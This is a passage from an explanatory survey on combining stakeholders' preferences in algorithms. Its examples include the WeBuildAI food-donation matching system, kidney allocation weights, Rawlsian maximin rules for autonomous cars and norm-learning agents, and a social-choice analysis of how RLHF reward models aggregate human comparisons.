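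The method also affected what people cared about. The comparisons made one staff member think of daily logistics, so her learned model favoured short journeys. Her written rules gave more weight to income and poverty. She chose the learned model because it seemed more realistic to her, though the rule-based one appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking.

### How many votes each group got

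For each donation, every model ranks the available charities and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, rather than every model getting equal votes. The researchers averaged the vote shares that participants proposed for each group and divided each group's votes equally among its models.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
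|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Charities | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of 15 participants gave staff the largest share because staff know the whole operation. Fourteen gave donors the smallest share or tied them for smallest, and the donors themselves agreed.

The weights can change who gets the food. Suppose all the staff and donors rank a nearby shelter first and a poorer, more distant pantry second, while all the charities and volunteers do the reverse. The shelter wins by 57 votes to 43, although 14 of the 23 models rank the pantry first.

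Staff's experience is a good reason to trust them about which deliveries are practical, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much poverty should matter. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point about kidney allocation, where medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much a patient's small children should count. A designer could ask staff to rule out impractical deliveries and then give everyone an equal vote on the rest.

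Lee and colleagues think participants are unlikely to gain by misreporting their preferences, because each model influences many decisions that nobody can foresee. That may be too optimistic, since a charity with 50 clients can know it will benefit if small charities rank higher without foreseeing particular donations.

The dispatcher sees the top 12 charities and makes the final choice. The screen highlights the features that make a charity stand out, such as a high poverty rate. It also shows the charity's Borda score and average rank within each stakeholder group. The top 12 often included no group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see the groups' first choices as well.

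### Effects on equity and efficiency

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Share received by the half of charities that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = one charity gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
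| Median poverty rate in clients' neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing charities at random would have spread donations more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer neighbourhoods.

The algorithm improved both equity and efficiency, which had been expected to conflict. It could do so because dispatchers working from memory had overlooked charities that were both needier and closer. But any program that checks the whole database might have found these charities. Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with a formula written by a single designer, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from participation. The test was also a simulation, so although the program checked opening hours and food types, a charity might still have turned down a donation.

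### What participants said about fairness

All participants said involving several groups made the algorithm and 412 Food Rescue seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Eight participants came to view the organization more favourably, several of them because they had found the decisions hard themselves.

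Openness could also reduce trust. Another volunteer considered the algorithm fair but trusted the organization less after learning that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty. She also doubted that everyone else had put as much care into their models as she had.

Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. Staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour mid-sized or large charities.

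These opinions come from people who volunteered for the study and spent hours on it. They don't show whether a charity that took no part would accept the algorithm's decisions.

### What 412 Food Rescue uses now

In 2019, using the system in daily work was still a plan. Dispatchers later received a different tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which is part of Food Rescue Hero, a software platform that grew out of 412 Food Rescue. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the work began with research by Lee and a colleague into which facts matter when choosing a charity. The tool removes charities that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or haven't received a donation for a while. The description mentions no stakeholder models or vote, so the voting system seems not to have gone into regular use.

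The new tool also uses a narrower definition of equity. WeBuildAI's participants could give extra weight to poor neighbourhoods, whereas Suggested Nonprofits mainly favours charities that have waited longest. Food Rescue Hero left out local data on food insecurity because some of the regions it serves lack that data.

The tool became widely available in 2024, and Food Rescue Hero (2024) reported that more food was going to charities that had previously received little. Ridge later wrote in *People Over Algorithms* that charities in the lowest quarter were receiving twice as many donations as before. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, since charities tend to do better after an unusually bad period. The platform is still in wide use, and Food Rescue Hero announced in August that volunteers had used it for a million deliveries (*One Million Food Rescues*, 2026).

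Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's models make the decisions, from indirect participation, in which designers listen to people and then write the algorithm themselves. Suggested Nonprofits and a recent project at Feeding America, a US network of food banks, are both closer to the indirect kind. Stanford (2026) reports that researchers interviewed food banks and then overhauled the network's system for matching donations.

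### When none of the options is good

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that collecting preferences over fixed options can get in the way of justice. They studied San Francisco, which in 2011 introduced a new system for assigning children to public schools. Families could rank any of the city's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm satisfied the rankings as far as places allowed. The school district wanted diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, but segregation got worse. In 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

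Robertson and Salehi blame three assumptions. One is that families have settled preferences for the algorithm to collect. In interviews, parents described time-consuming school tours and advice from other parents. White, well-off parents said their peers strongly preferred the same few schools, often ones with more white, well-off pupils. The algorithm then treated families' rankings as evidence of how much each family valued each school.

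Another assumption is that a ranking expresses everything a family needs. A parent without a car may be unable to choose a school that has no bus route. Families also cannot use a ranking of existing schools to ask for better ones nearby. The city's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted high-quality programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities to get a good education.

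The last assumption is that satisfying more preferences makes the group better off. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of these children got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

The argument is strongest where people can influence a policy only through their preferences. Robertson and Salehi accept that preferences can be useful when stakeholders have fairly equal power. They also suggest letting families weigh the system's rules, as stakeholders did in WeBuildAI, instead of only ranking schools.

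WeBuildAI answers part of the critique well. Its participants judged which of two unnamed charities should get food, rather than asking for food for themselves. They could reconsider over several sessions, and one volunteer who had been inconsistent about charity size decided that it shouldn't matter. The resulting algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas, so combining preferences doesn't have to reproduce existing inequalities.

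One valid criticism is that the options were fixed. Participants could decide where a carload of food should go, but not whether 412 Food Rescue could do more good by spending the money on something else. Power was also unequal, since staff had nearly half the votes, clients had none, and volunteering required a car and free time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge these barriers and planned to include clients later.

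*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI, interviewed 12 of the researchers, and found similar limits. Most projects consulted people about details and left the main decisions to the designers. An anonymous researcher who had worked on allocating resources regretted leaving out the people the project was meant to benefit, and said participants' priorities had changed so much during the questioning that modelling them was like "trying to hit a moving target". The paper concludes that a trained model captures only a snapshot of someone's values.

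In written comments, people can raise problems that no list of factors includes. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool, built with 412 Food Rescue, that sorts volunteers' feedback so that staff can act on it. The tool gives volunteers another way to be heard, but it still leaves out clients.

### What a learned weight measures

The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues raises a different problem, which is what the learned numbers mean. From the answers of the 289 online workers, the researchers gave each of the eight types of patient a score, using this form of the Bradley–Terry model:

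P(A over B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

If people choose A over B 90% of the time, A's score is nine times B's. The scores reflect only how reliably people choose A, so, as Noothigattu and colleagues objected, this doesn't make A nine times as valuable. Suppose everyone thinks a 30-year-old has a slightly stronger claim than a 31-year-old. They would all choose the 30-year-old, and the model would push the 31-year-old's score toward zero, although nobody considers that patient's life nearly worthless.

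In the study, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission scored 0.0028. An algorithm that maximized the total score would save one patient like the first rather than 300 like the second. No participant had endorsed such a choice, because every question compared one patient with one other.

This is why the scores only break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of matches with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

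The size of the scores can still matter in a tie. Suppose one set of matches saves the patients with the highest and lowest scores. Another saves two patients of the second-ranked type, 30-year-olds who rarely drank and have skin cancer in remission, with a score of 0.236 each. The first set wins, with a total of about 1.00 against 0.47. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that kept the same ranking but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With those weights, the second set wins by 1.998 to 1.993.

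Such reversals made little difference in the simulations, but the ranking itself mattered. Without priorities, every type of patient had about a 62% chance of a match. When priorities were used only to break ties, the overall rate stayed the same, but patients of the top-ranked type got a match nearly twice as often as those of the bottom-ranked type.

### Public comparisons in US kidney policy

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, has used pairwise comparisons to help design a new policy for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) describes an online exercise, open to the public, that used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people say how much more important one attribute is than another, such as medical urgency compared with expected survival after the transplant.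 People state the strength of their preferences directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from how often they choose an option, though they may find such numbers hard to give.

According to OPTN (2025), its committees used the answers to choose initial weights, had experts model the consequences, and then worked with researchers at MIT to improve the policy. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) reports that the team cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. The team could then test thousands of policies, and committee members could explore the results on an interactive website.

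The committee could therefore judge a set of weights by how it would affect patients. The food-rescue participants and the online workers couldn't do this while giving their answers. Robertson and Salehi report that simulations had similarly led San Francisco officials in 2014 to reject a proposal to put local children ahead of those from underserved neighbourhoods.

Simulations don't show which consequences are acceptable, and the public still had only an advisory role in the kidney policy. In March 2025, three years after the exercise, OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) was still open for comment, and attendees of one regional meeting reported significant concerns, particularly about how the policy would distribute lower-quality kidneys.

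## How have Rawls's ideas of justice been built into agents?

An agent that combines people's preferences by vote can leave the worst-off person with almost nothing, so some designers instead give the agent a principle of justice in advance. Several have chosen maximin, which Rawls defended as the rational choice behind the veil of ignorance.

### A car that protects whoever is most at risk

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a maximin rule for unavoidable crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action it could take, then follows three steps:

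1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each action.
2. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.
3. If actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next-lowest chances. If nothing is left to compare, choose at random.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a car with one passenger and four pedestrians who step into the road. If the car brakes, it still hits the pedestrians, and each has a 5% chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99% chance. The car chooses the action that gives the worst-off person the better chance of surviving, so it brakes. On average, 1.2 of the five people survive, compared with 4.0 if it had swerved. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve.

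Survival chances avoid one problem that maximin has with utilities. A 5% chance is the same for everyone, so nobody can gain influence by using bigger numbers, as Cleo could. *Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) extends the idea to what Rawls called primary goods, which people need whatever else they want. Leben's list is life, health, opportunity and essential resources. The agent assumes that everyone values these goods equally unless a person says otherwise. For example, a robot shop assistant should sell cigarettes to an informed adult, even though smoking harms the customer's health. A car about to crash has no time to ask, so it relies on the assumption.

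People's preferences therefore matter much less here than in a vote. They can change the agent's estimate of how much a person would lose, but not the rule it uses to compare losses. Leben also limits the car to considering facts that affect a person's chance of surviving a collision, such as age, size, speed, angle and protection. This excludes occupation and wealth, and Leben criticizes the Moral Machine for asking people to judge by such traits.

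Leben suggests building the rule into a steering system by treating the map as a landscape. The destination is a valley and each obstacle is a hill, whose height depends on the risk of death to the worst-off person in a collision. The car takes the downhill path between the hills. This lets the rule influence small adjustments on every trip as well as rare emergencies. But a deep enough valley can cancel out a hill, so a strong goal could outweigh a risk to somebody's life. Leben accepts this, but a designer who doesn't could use hard constraints, as Greene and colleagues proposed.

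### A hard case for maximin

Suppose a car has two options that affect ten people:

| | One person's chance | Each of the other nine | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10% | 90% | 8.2 |
| Option 2 | 11% | 11% | 1.1 |

Option 2 is the maximin choice. It raises one person's chance of survival by one percentage point but lowers nine others' by 79 points each, so about seven more people die on average.

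The result also depends on tiny differences. If option 2 gave everyone a 10% chance of survival instead of 11%, the lowest chances would tie. Leben's 2017 algorithm set aside every tied value at once, so it would have chosen at random between killing one person and killing five. Leben later switched to leximin, which sets aside one tied value per option. With the tie at 10%, leximin compares the remaining nine chances of 90% with nine of 10%, and picks option 1. One percentage point therefore reverses the decision, and a car is unlikely to estimate anyone's survival that precisely. A designer could treat close values as ties, but would then have to justify the threshold.

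Leben defends maximin with a "thick" veil of ignorance, which hides how many people are in each position. Someone who knew they had an equal chance of being any of ten people would have an 82% chance of survival under option 1 and 11% under option 2. Behind the thick veil, they know only that option 1 gives a 10% chance to somebody, who could be one person or nearly everyone. Leben argues that the numbers should stay hidden because people who know that a bad position is rare can discount it, whereas people who don't know all have the same interest in improving it. He adds that maximin leads people to cooperate in some games where maximizing the total does not. Philosophical Disquisitions reports the further reply that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if an agent follows it consistently.

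The thick veil explains why an ignorant person might choose option 2, but the car has already counted the people. Leximin needs the count too, since it can't rank one death above five without it. Leben answers that it is worse for many people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer the same harm, whoever you turn out to be. That is plausible, but if numbers matter when the harms are equal, it is hard to see why they should stop mattering when the harms differ by one point. Every rule has some strange results, but a designer can still prefer a rule whose results are less strange or less deadly.

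Feldhaus (2026), in *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Geoff Keeling, that the algorithm would save one passenger's life even if this left any number of pedestrians with lifelong, debilitating injuries. Leben replied that such a choice is very unlikely to arise, and that he would always rather be an injured pedestrian than the dead passenger. Feldhaus points out that not everyone shares this preference, since some people who suffer severely choose to die. Leben also compares the passenger with only one pedestrian at a time, while Keeling's objection depends on how many are injured.

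Another worry is that the algorithm penalizes people for being careful. A car that must hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Leben responds that it still makes sense to wear a helmet, because ordinary crashes are far more common than crashes in which a car must choose whom to hit. He also denies that the car is punishing anyone, since it is designed only to raise the lowest chance of survival. The first reply is convincing, but the second doesn't change the fact that the rider with the helmet bears the risk because of a precaution the other rider didn't take.

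### How Rawlsian is the algorithm?

Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions. Feldhaus makes the objection more specific by using Rawls's four stages for choosing and applying principles. People choose principles behind the veil of ignorance, then write a constitution, then pass laws, and finally apply the laws to particular cases. They learn more facts at each stage, and by the last they know all the relevant ones. A crash is a particular case, so a car that followed Rawls would apply just laws with full information instead of going back behind the veil.

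Leben knows that he is applying Rawls's theory to individual decisions, and justifies this by arguing that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation and that maximin solves them best. Feldhaus replies that morality may have started that way and since become something more, as people's concern for those who cannot cooperate suggests. The objection means that using maximin for cars needs a defence other than Rawls's, though it doesn't show that the rule is wrong for them.

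The distinction between institutions and single decisions also matters in practice. Suppose one agent allocates housing, another medical care and a third school places, and each helps only the person who is worst off in its own area. Someone who is second worst off in all three areas may be the worst off overall, yet none of the agents helps them.

Leben also departs from Rawls by measuring how much people gain or lose, not just how much they end up with. In one of his examples, one person has 90 units of health and five others have 5 each. One action would bring everyone to 30. Another would raise the healthiest person to 99 and the others to 10. Leben's method selects the second action because nobody loses anything, even though it leaves the five people much less healthy than the first would. The "worst-off" person is whoever loses most, who may be the person who started with most. This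 rarely matters in a crash, because everyone starts with nearly the same chance of survival, but it would matter a great deal in an agent that allocated medical care.

### Agents that learn to share

A Rawlsian agent can also take account of what people value. Elessar, a framework from 2020, is for agents in social settings where several people's values are at stake. For example, an agent might weigh its user's wish to share a group photograph against a friend's wish for privacy. It combines the users' preferences among values and picks an action by scoring the options on several criteria. In simulations based on a survey of people's values and attitudes, Elessar agents treated the worst-off more fairly than the baseline agents did and gave users a satisfactory social experience. These results held in societies of different sizes and with different numbers of connections between agents.

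Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) point out in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* that Elessar agents don't learn from experience. Agents built with their own design, RAWL·E, do learn from experience. They also rely on a principle instead of preferences, because agents that copy what people already want or do may copy injustice too.

Four RAWL·E agents live in a simulated world where they must eat berries to stay healthy. Each can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. In one version, each agent has its own garden plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. In the other, tall agents can pick berries only from trees and short agents only from the ground. Both versions produce inequality that the agents can reduce by sharing.

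The agents learn by reinforcement. After each action, an ethics module checks the lowest well-being in the group, where well-being means how long an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The agent gets an extra reward of 0.4 if its action raised that minimum, and loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but didn't. A separate module records the agent's habits as if-then rules. When 90% of the agents have the same rule, it counts as a social norm. One norm that emerged was to throw a berry when the agent was healthy, had a moderate supply and saw that a neighbour was doing badly.

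Woodgate and colleagues compared RAWL·E agents with ordinary reinforcement learners that had no ethics module. Both kinds received a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. For finding or eating a berry, RAWL·E agents received 0.8 and the others received 1, to avoid giving RAWL·E agents an advantage. The table shows averages for the game with garden plots, over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps.

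| | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index, 0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Inequality of berries eaten (Gini index) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The differences in the fewest and total berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was negligible. The other improvements were clear. The differences in the second version were in the same direction but smaller.

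The lowest well-being rose, as expected, since the researchers rewarded agents for raising it. The rise in total well-being is more interesting because it means that the group as a whole lost nothing by protecting the worst-off. But the game makes this easy. A berry is worth the same to whoever eats it, so an agent that gives one away loses no more than the other gains. The agents never face a choice like the one between 10% and 11%, where a tiny benefit to one person means a large loss for others. The researchers also compared these agents only with agents that had no ethical principle, so the experiment doesn't show that maximin works better than rewarding agents for the group's total or for Nash welfare.

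RAWL·E doesn't strictly follow maximin either. The 0.4 reward is one of several, so an agent may learn to eat a berry itself when that brings more reward. The 0.4 is also the same whether an action helps the worst-off agent a lot or a little. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that putting ethics and self-interest on one numerical scale allows hidden trade-offs between them. Each RAWL·E agent can also observe everyone's well-being exactly, which would be difficult with real users.

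*Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) describes a later design, PriENE, whose agents combine several ethical principles. In another berry-harvesting game, groups of these agents were fairer and more sustainable than groups that followed a single principle. So even in this simple setting, an agent may do better if it does not rely on maximin alone.

### What people choose

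Researchers can partly test what people choose behind a veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023), reports five studies with 2,508 people. Participants played a group game in which some members had better positions than others. They chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help the group, either giving priority to the worst-off or maximizing the group's total.

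People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to keep that choice after learning their position, even when switching would have benefited them. Differences in people's attitudes to risk did not adequately explain their choices. This is relevant to the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi because it suggests that people behind the veil are doing more than guarding against bad luck.

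In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to judge, as outsiders, which of three health proposals was the best compromise for three groups of equal size. In one example, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would save every group $51. The first proposal has the higher utilitarian sum, 203 to 153, but the second scores higher on Nash welfare, the paper's "contractualist" rule.

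When Nash welfare and the utilitarian rule favored different proposals, most people chose the Nash welfare option. Among those who saw charts of the proposals, 67% to 76% chose it and 11% to 18% chose the utilitarian option. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. Many people in that group probably struggled with the numbers, since only 42% chose the recommended option when the two rules agreed, and guessing would have given 33%. People also strongly preferred Nash welfare to maximin when those two disagreed. All participants were US adults.

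In both studies, many people wanted an agent to give extra weight to those who have less. The results differ on whether it should follow maximin, but the participants weren't answering the same question. Weidinger and colleagues offered no compromise between maximizing the total and helping the worst-off, so some of their participants might have chosen Nash welfare if it had been an option. The participants in the compromise study weren't behind a veil of ignorance.

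The cases in this section show how far apart the rules can be:

| Case | Utilitarian sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper medical visits | $1, $101, $101 | $51 each | $51 each |
| One passenger, four pedestrians | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |
| Ten people at risk | Option 1 | Option 1 | Option 2 |

Moore and colleagues note that all three rules lie on a single scale of aversion to inequality, called α. The sum is at α = 0, Nash welfare at α = 1 and maximin at infinity. For values other than 1, the standard formula for a group's welfare is:

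W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, or in a crash their chance of survival. In the case with the passenger and the pedestrians, braking becomes the better choice once α passes about 1.8. That is a stronger aversion to inequality than in Nash welfare, but not an extreme one. In the case with ten people, option 2 is better only when α is above about 25. So someone who gives the worst-off a strong but limited priority could consistently accept Leben's answer in the first case and reject it in the second.

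Nash welfare would not be a safe replacement in every crash. If an action leaves one person with no chance of survival, the product of everyone's chances is zero, no matter how many others it saves. Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by using only utilities of one or more, but a car cannot do this with probabilities, which never exceed one. Neither study covered crashes, and people who want fair savings on medical visits may judge differently when lives are at stake.

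### One agent for everyone or one each?

Leben's car weighs the interests of everyone in the crash, but a manufacturer might prefer one that puts its buyer first. Leben reports that in 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager described the company's priority as "Save the one in the car". Assistants that shop, book or negotiate for their users raise the same question of whether to favor the user or weigh everyone's interests.

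When users share resources, one agent that serves them all may do better for the group than a separate agent for each user. A personal agent benefits its user by taking more of a shared resource, while most of the harm falls on other users. A shared agent can take all of that harm into account. But a result that is better for the group may still be bad for its worst-off member. A shared agent also needs a rule for combining its users' interests, and if that rule is unfair, users have no agents of their own to object for them.

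RAWL·E offers a middle way, in which everyone has a separate agent but all the agents give some weight to the worst-off. This arrangement depends on users keeping such agents. A user with a rich garden plot could switch to a selfish agent and still receive berries from the others in hard times. Woodgate and colleagues tested only groups whose agents were all of the same kind, so it is unknown whether sharing would continue if some users switched.

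## How does training on human feedback combine people's preferences?

A chatbot is usually a shared agent, because one model answers millions of people who disagree about what a good answer is. Its developers combine people's preferences during training, often without deciding on a rule for doing so. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). It has three steps:

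1. People see a prompt with two answers from a language model and pick the better one.
2. The developers train a reward model on these choices. It gives each answer a score, called a reward, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two rewards into a predicted choice.
3. The developers adjust the language model so that it gives answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

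If the third step works perfectly, the probability of each answer y changes like this:

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(k · r(y))

Here r(y) is the reward, ∝ means "is proportional to", and k is larger when the penalty is weaker.

This method gives each answer only one reward, so it treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when people really disagree.

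### Why the reward model works like a Borda count

In the earlier Borda example, three of the five voters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 56.7% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 100% | 63.3% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 50% | 30.0% |

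The average is the Borda score on a different scale, so B comes first. Suppose the developers have unlimited comparisons, all pairs come up equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any reward. It must then rank the answers by their Borda scores, for these reasons:

1. Training raises an answer's reward when the answer wins more often than the model predicted, and lowers it when the answer wins less often. The rewards stop changing when these corrections cancel out. At that point, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average, which is its Borda score.
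2. The average predicted win rate of an answer with reward t is the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(t − r(z))) over all the answers z. Every answer faces the same list, so this formula is the same for all of them.
3. The formula gives a larger number when t is larger. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

In the example, the rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

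The third step of training can magnify this error. If the original model gives each answer a third of the time, the new one gives B 51% of the time when k is 1 and over 95% when k is 10. Most users would then nearly always get an answer they like less than A.

There is still an argument for B, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five rank A last. But Halpern and colleagues note a classic criticism of the Borda count, which is that rewarding broad support gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

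Many developers replace people's individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. This can change the winner, even though it looks like data cleaning. A then wins both of its comparisons and comes first. This ranking follows the Copeland rule, which orders options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

### Near-copies of an answer

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the developers' list contains four versions of A instead of one, and people choose between the versions at random. Each version of A now has an average win rate of (4 × 50% + 60% + 60%) / 6 = 53.3%, while B has (4 × 40% + 50% + 100%) / 6 = 51.7%. The versions of A overtake B even though nobody has changed their mind.

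Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward models have this weakness. They proposed weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other on the list. Four versions of A would then together count about as much as one, and B would be first again. In a test with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard model significantly more than the weighted one.

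The remedy depends on how the designer measures closeness. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose are almost identical as text, but one could be fatal.

### When the model overrules everyone

Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the text, so that they can also score answers that nobody has compared. This means they can't give every answer its own independent reward. As a result, a reward model can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

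Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, the number of examples in an answer and its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the people comparing answers, 80% prefer more examples and 20% prefer fewer. When two answers have the same number of examples, everyone prefers the more accurate one.

| Answer | Examples | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
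| R | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| S | 10 | 1 | 1.53 |

Everybody prefers Q to P, but the best-fitting model gives Q the lower reward. R beats P with 80% of the votes, and S beats R with 80% too. If R's one extra example is worth enough to explain its win over P, S's nine extra examples should make its win over R almost unanimous. The model therefore fits better if something counts against S. Because S is by far the most accurate answer, the best fit gives accuracy a negative weight of −1.47, while each example gets a weight of 0.30. The comparison between Q and P hardly affects the fit because their accuracy differs so little.

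An unrestricted model would rank Q above P, since Q does at least as well against every other answer. Adding more features would also fix this case. But Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such failures can occur with many training methods and with models richer than weighted sums. They don't expect perfect unanimity to be common, but the failure is still serious because every standard voting rule respects a unanimous preference.

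### How much benefit can be lost

A comparison shows which answer a person prefers but not how much they care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much total benefit can be lost as a result. It assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 in 99.3% of cases.

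Suppose 11.2% of users value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 88.8% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. At β = 5, every comparison splits 50–50, because a few strong preferences on one side balance many weak ones on the other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.112, compared with 0.044 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from these comparisons. If there are many answers, a method will almost certainly pick one of the others and achieve only about 40% of the possible average utility.

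Gölz and colleagues call this ratio distortion. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, for the population where it does worst. They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is 2.53, which comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. A tiny difference in utility changes the probability of a choice at a rate of 1.25 per unit, while a difference of a full unit changes it by only 0.49. Per unit of utility, weak preferences can therefore count about 2.5 times (1.25 / 0.49) as much as strong ones.

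Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It uses a game instead of rewards: two language models answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the answer they prefer. The developers look for a model that wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. The table gives the distortion of each method when β is large.

| Method | Free to give any answer | Must stay close to the original model |
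|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Standard training | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning does better because its model must do at least as well as every rival in a direct comparison, including the one with the highest average utility. Standard training compares the winner with the best answer only indirectly, through how each does against the rest. The curve can therefore distort the result twice, which gives an upper limit of 2.53², or 6.4, at β = 5.

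The exponential loss arises in a special case, where nearly all the comparisons involve an answer C that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits C well and scores the other answers, A and B, mainly by how they do against C. If the new model has to stay close to the original, it can't give C much more often and must choose between A and B, whose rewards are the least reliable.

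*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, showed that this loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. The loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and without a mismatch, standard training with a cap on rewards performs within a constant factor of the best possible method. The exponential result is therefore more a reason to collect comparisons carefully than a reason to abandon standard training. Developers can reduce the mismatch by asking people to compare the model's own answers.

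### Why one comparison can't show who loses

Maximizing total benefit is only one possible aim. Halpern and colleagues give the example of an answer Y that is worth 2 to everyone and an answer Z that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so they tie on total benefit. Y ranks higher under maximin, which compares the benefit to the worst-off people (2 for Y and 1 for Z). Y also ranks higher under Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together. For two people, that gives 2 × 2 = 4 for Y and 3 × 1 = 3 for Z.

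If each person makes one comparison, half choose Y and half choose Z. To see why this isn't enough, suppose Y has a neutral tone and a lot of detail, while Z has a formal tone and a medium amount of detail. Here are two possible populations:

| | Y: neutral, detailed | Z: formal, medium detail | Egalitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like formality and half dislike it; nobody cares about detail | 2 to everyone | 3 to half, 1 to half | Y |
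| Half like detail and half dislike it; nobody cares about tone | 3 to half, 1 to half | 2 to everyone | Z |

In both populations, people split evenly between any two answers, with those who see no difference tossing a coin. The developers would get the same data from both populations, however many people they asked, but the egalitarian choice is different in each.

Asking each person for two comparisons can separate the populations. The developers could ask everyone to choose between a formal, detailed answer and a casual, short one, and then between a formal, short answer and a casual, detailed one. Each question still splits people evenly, but people who care about tone will choose the same tone both times, while people who care about detail will choose a different tone each time.

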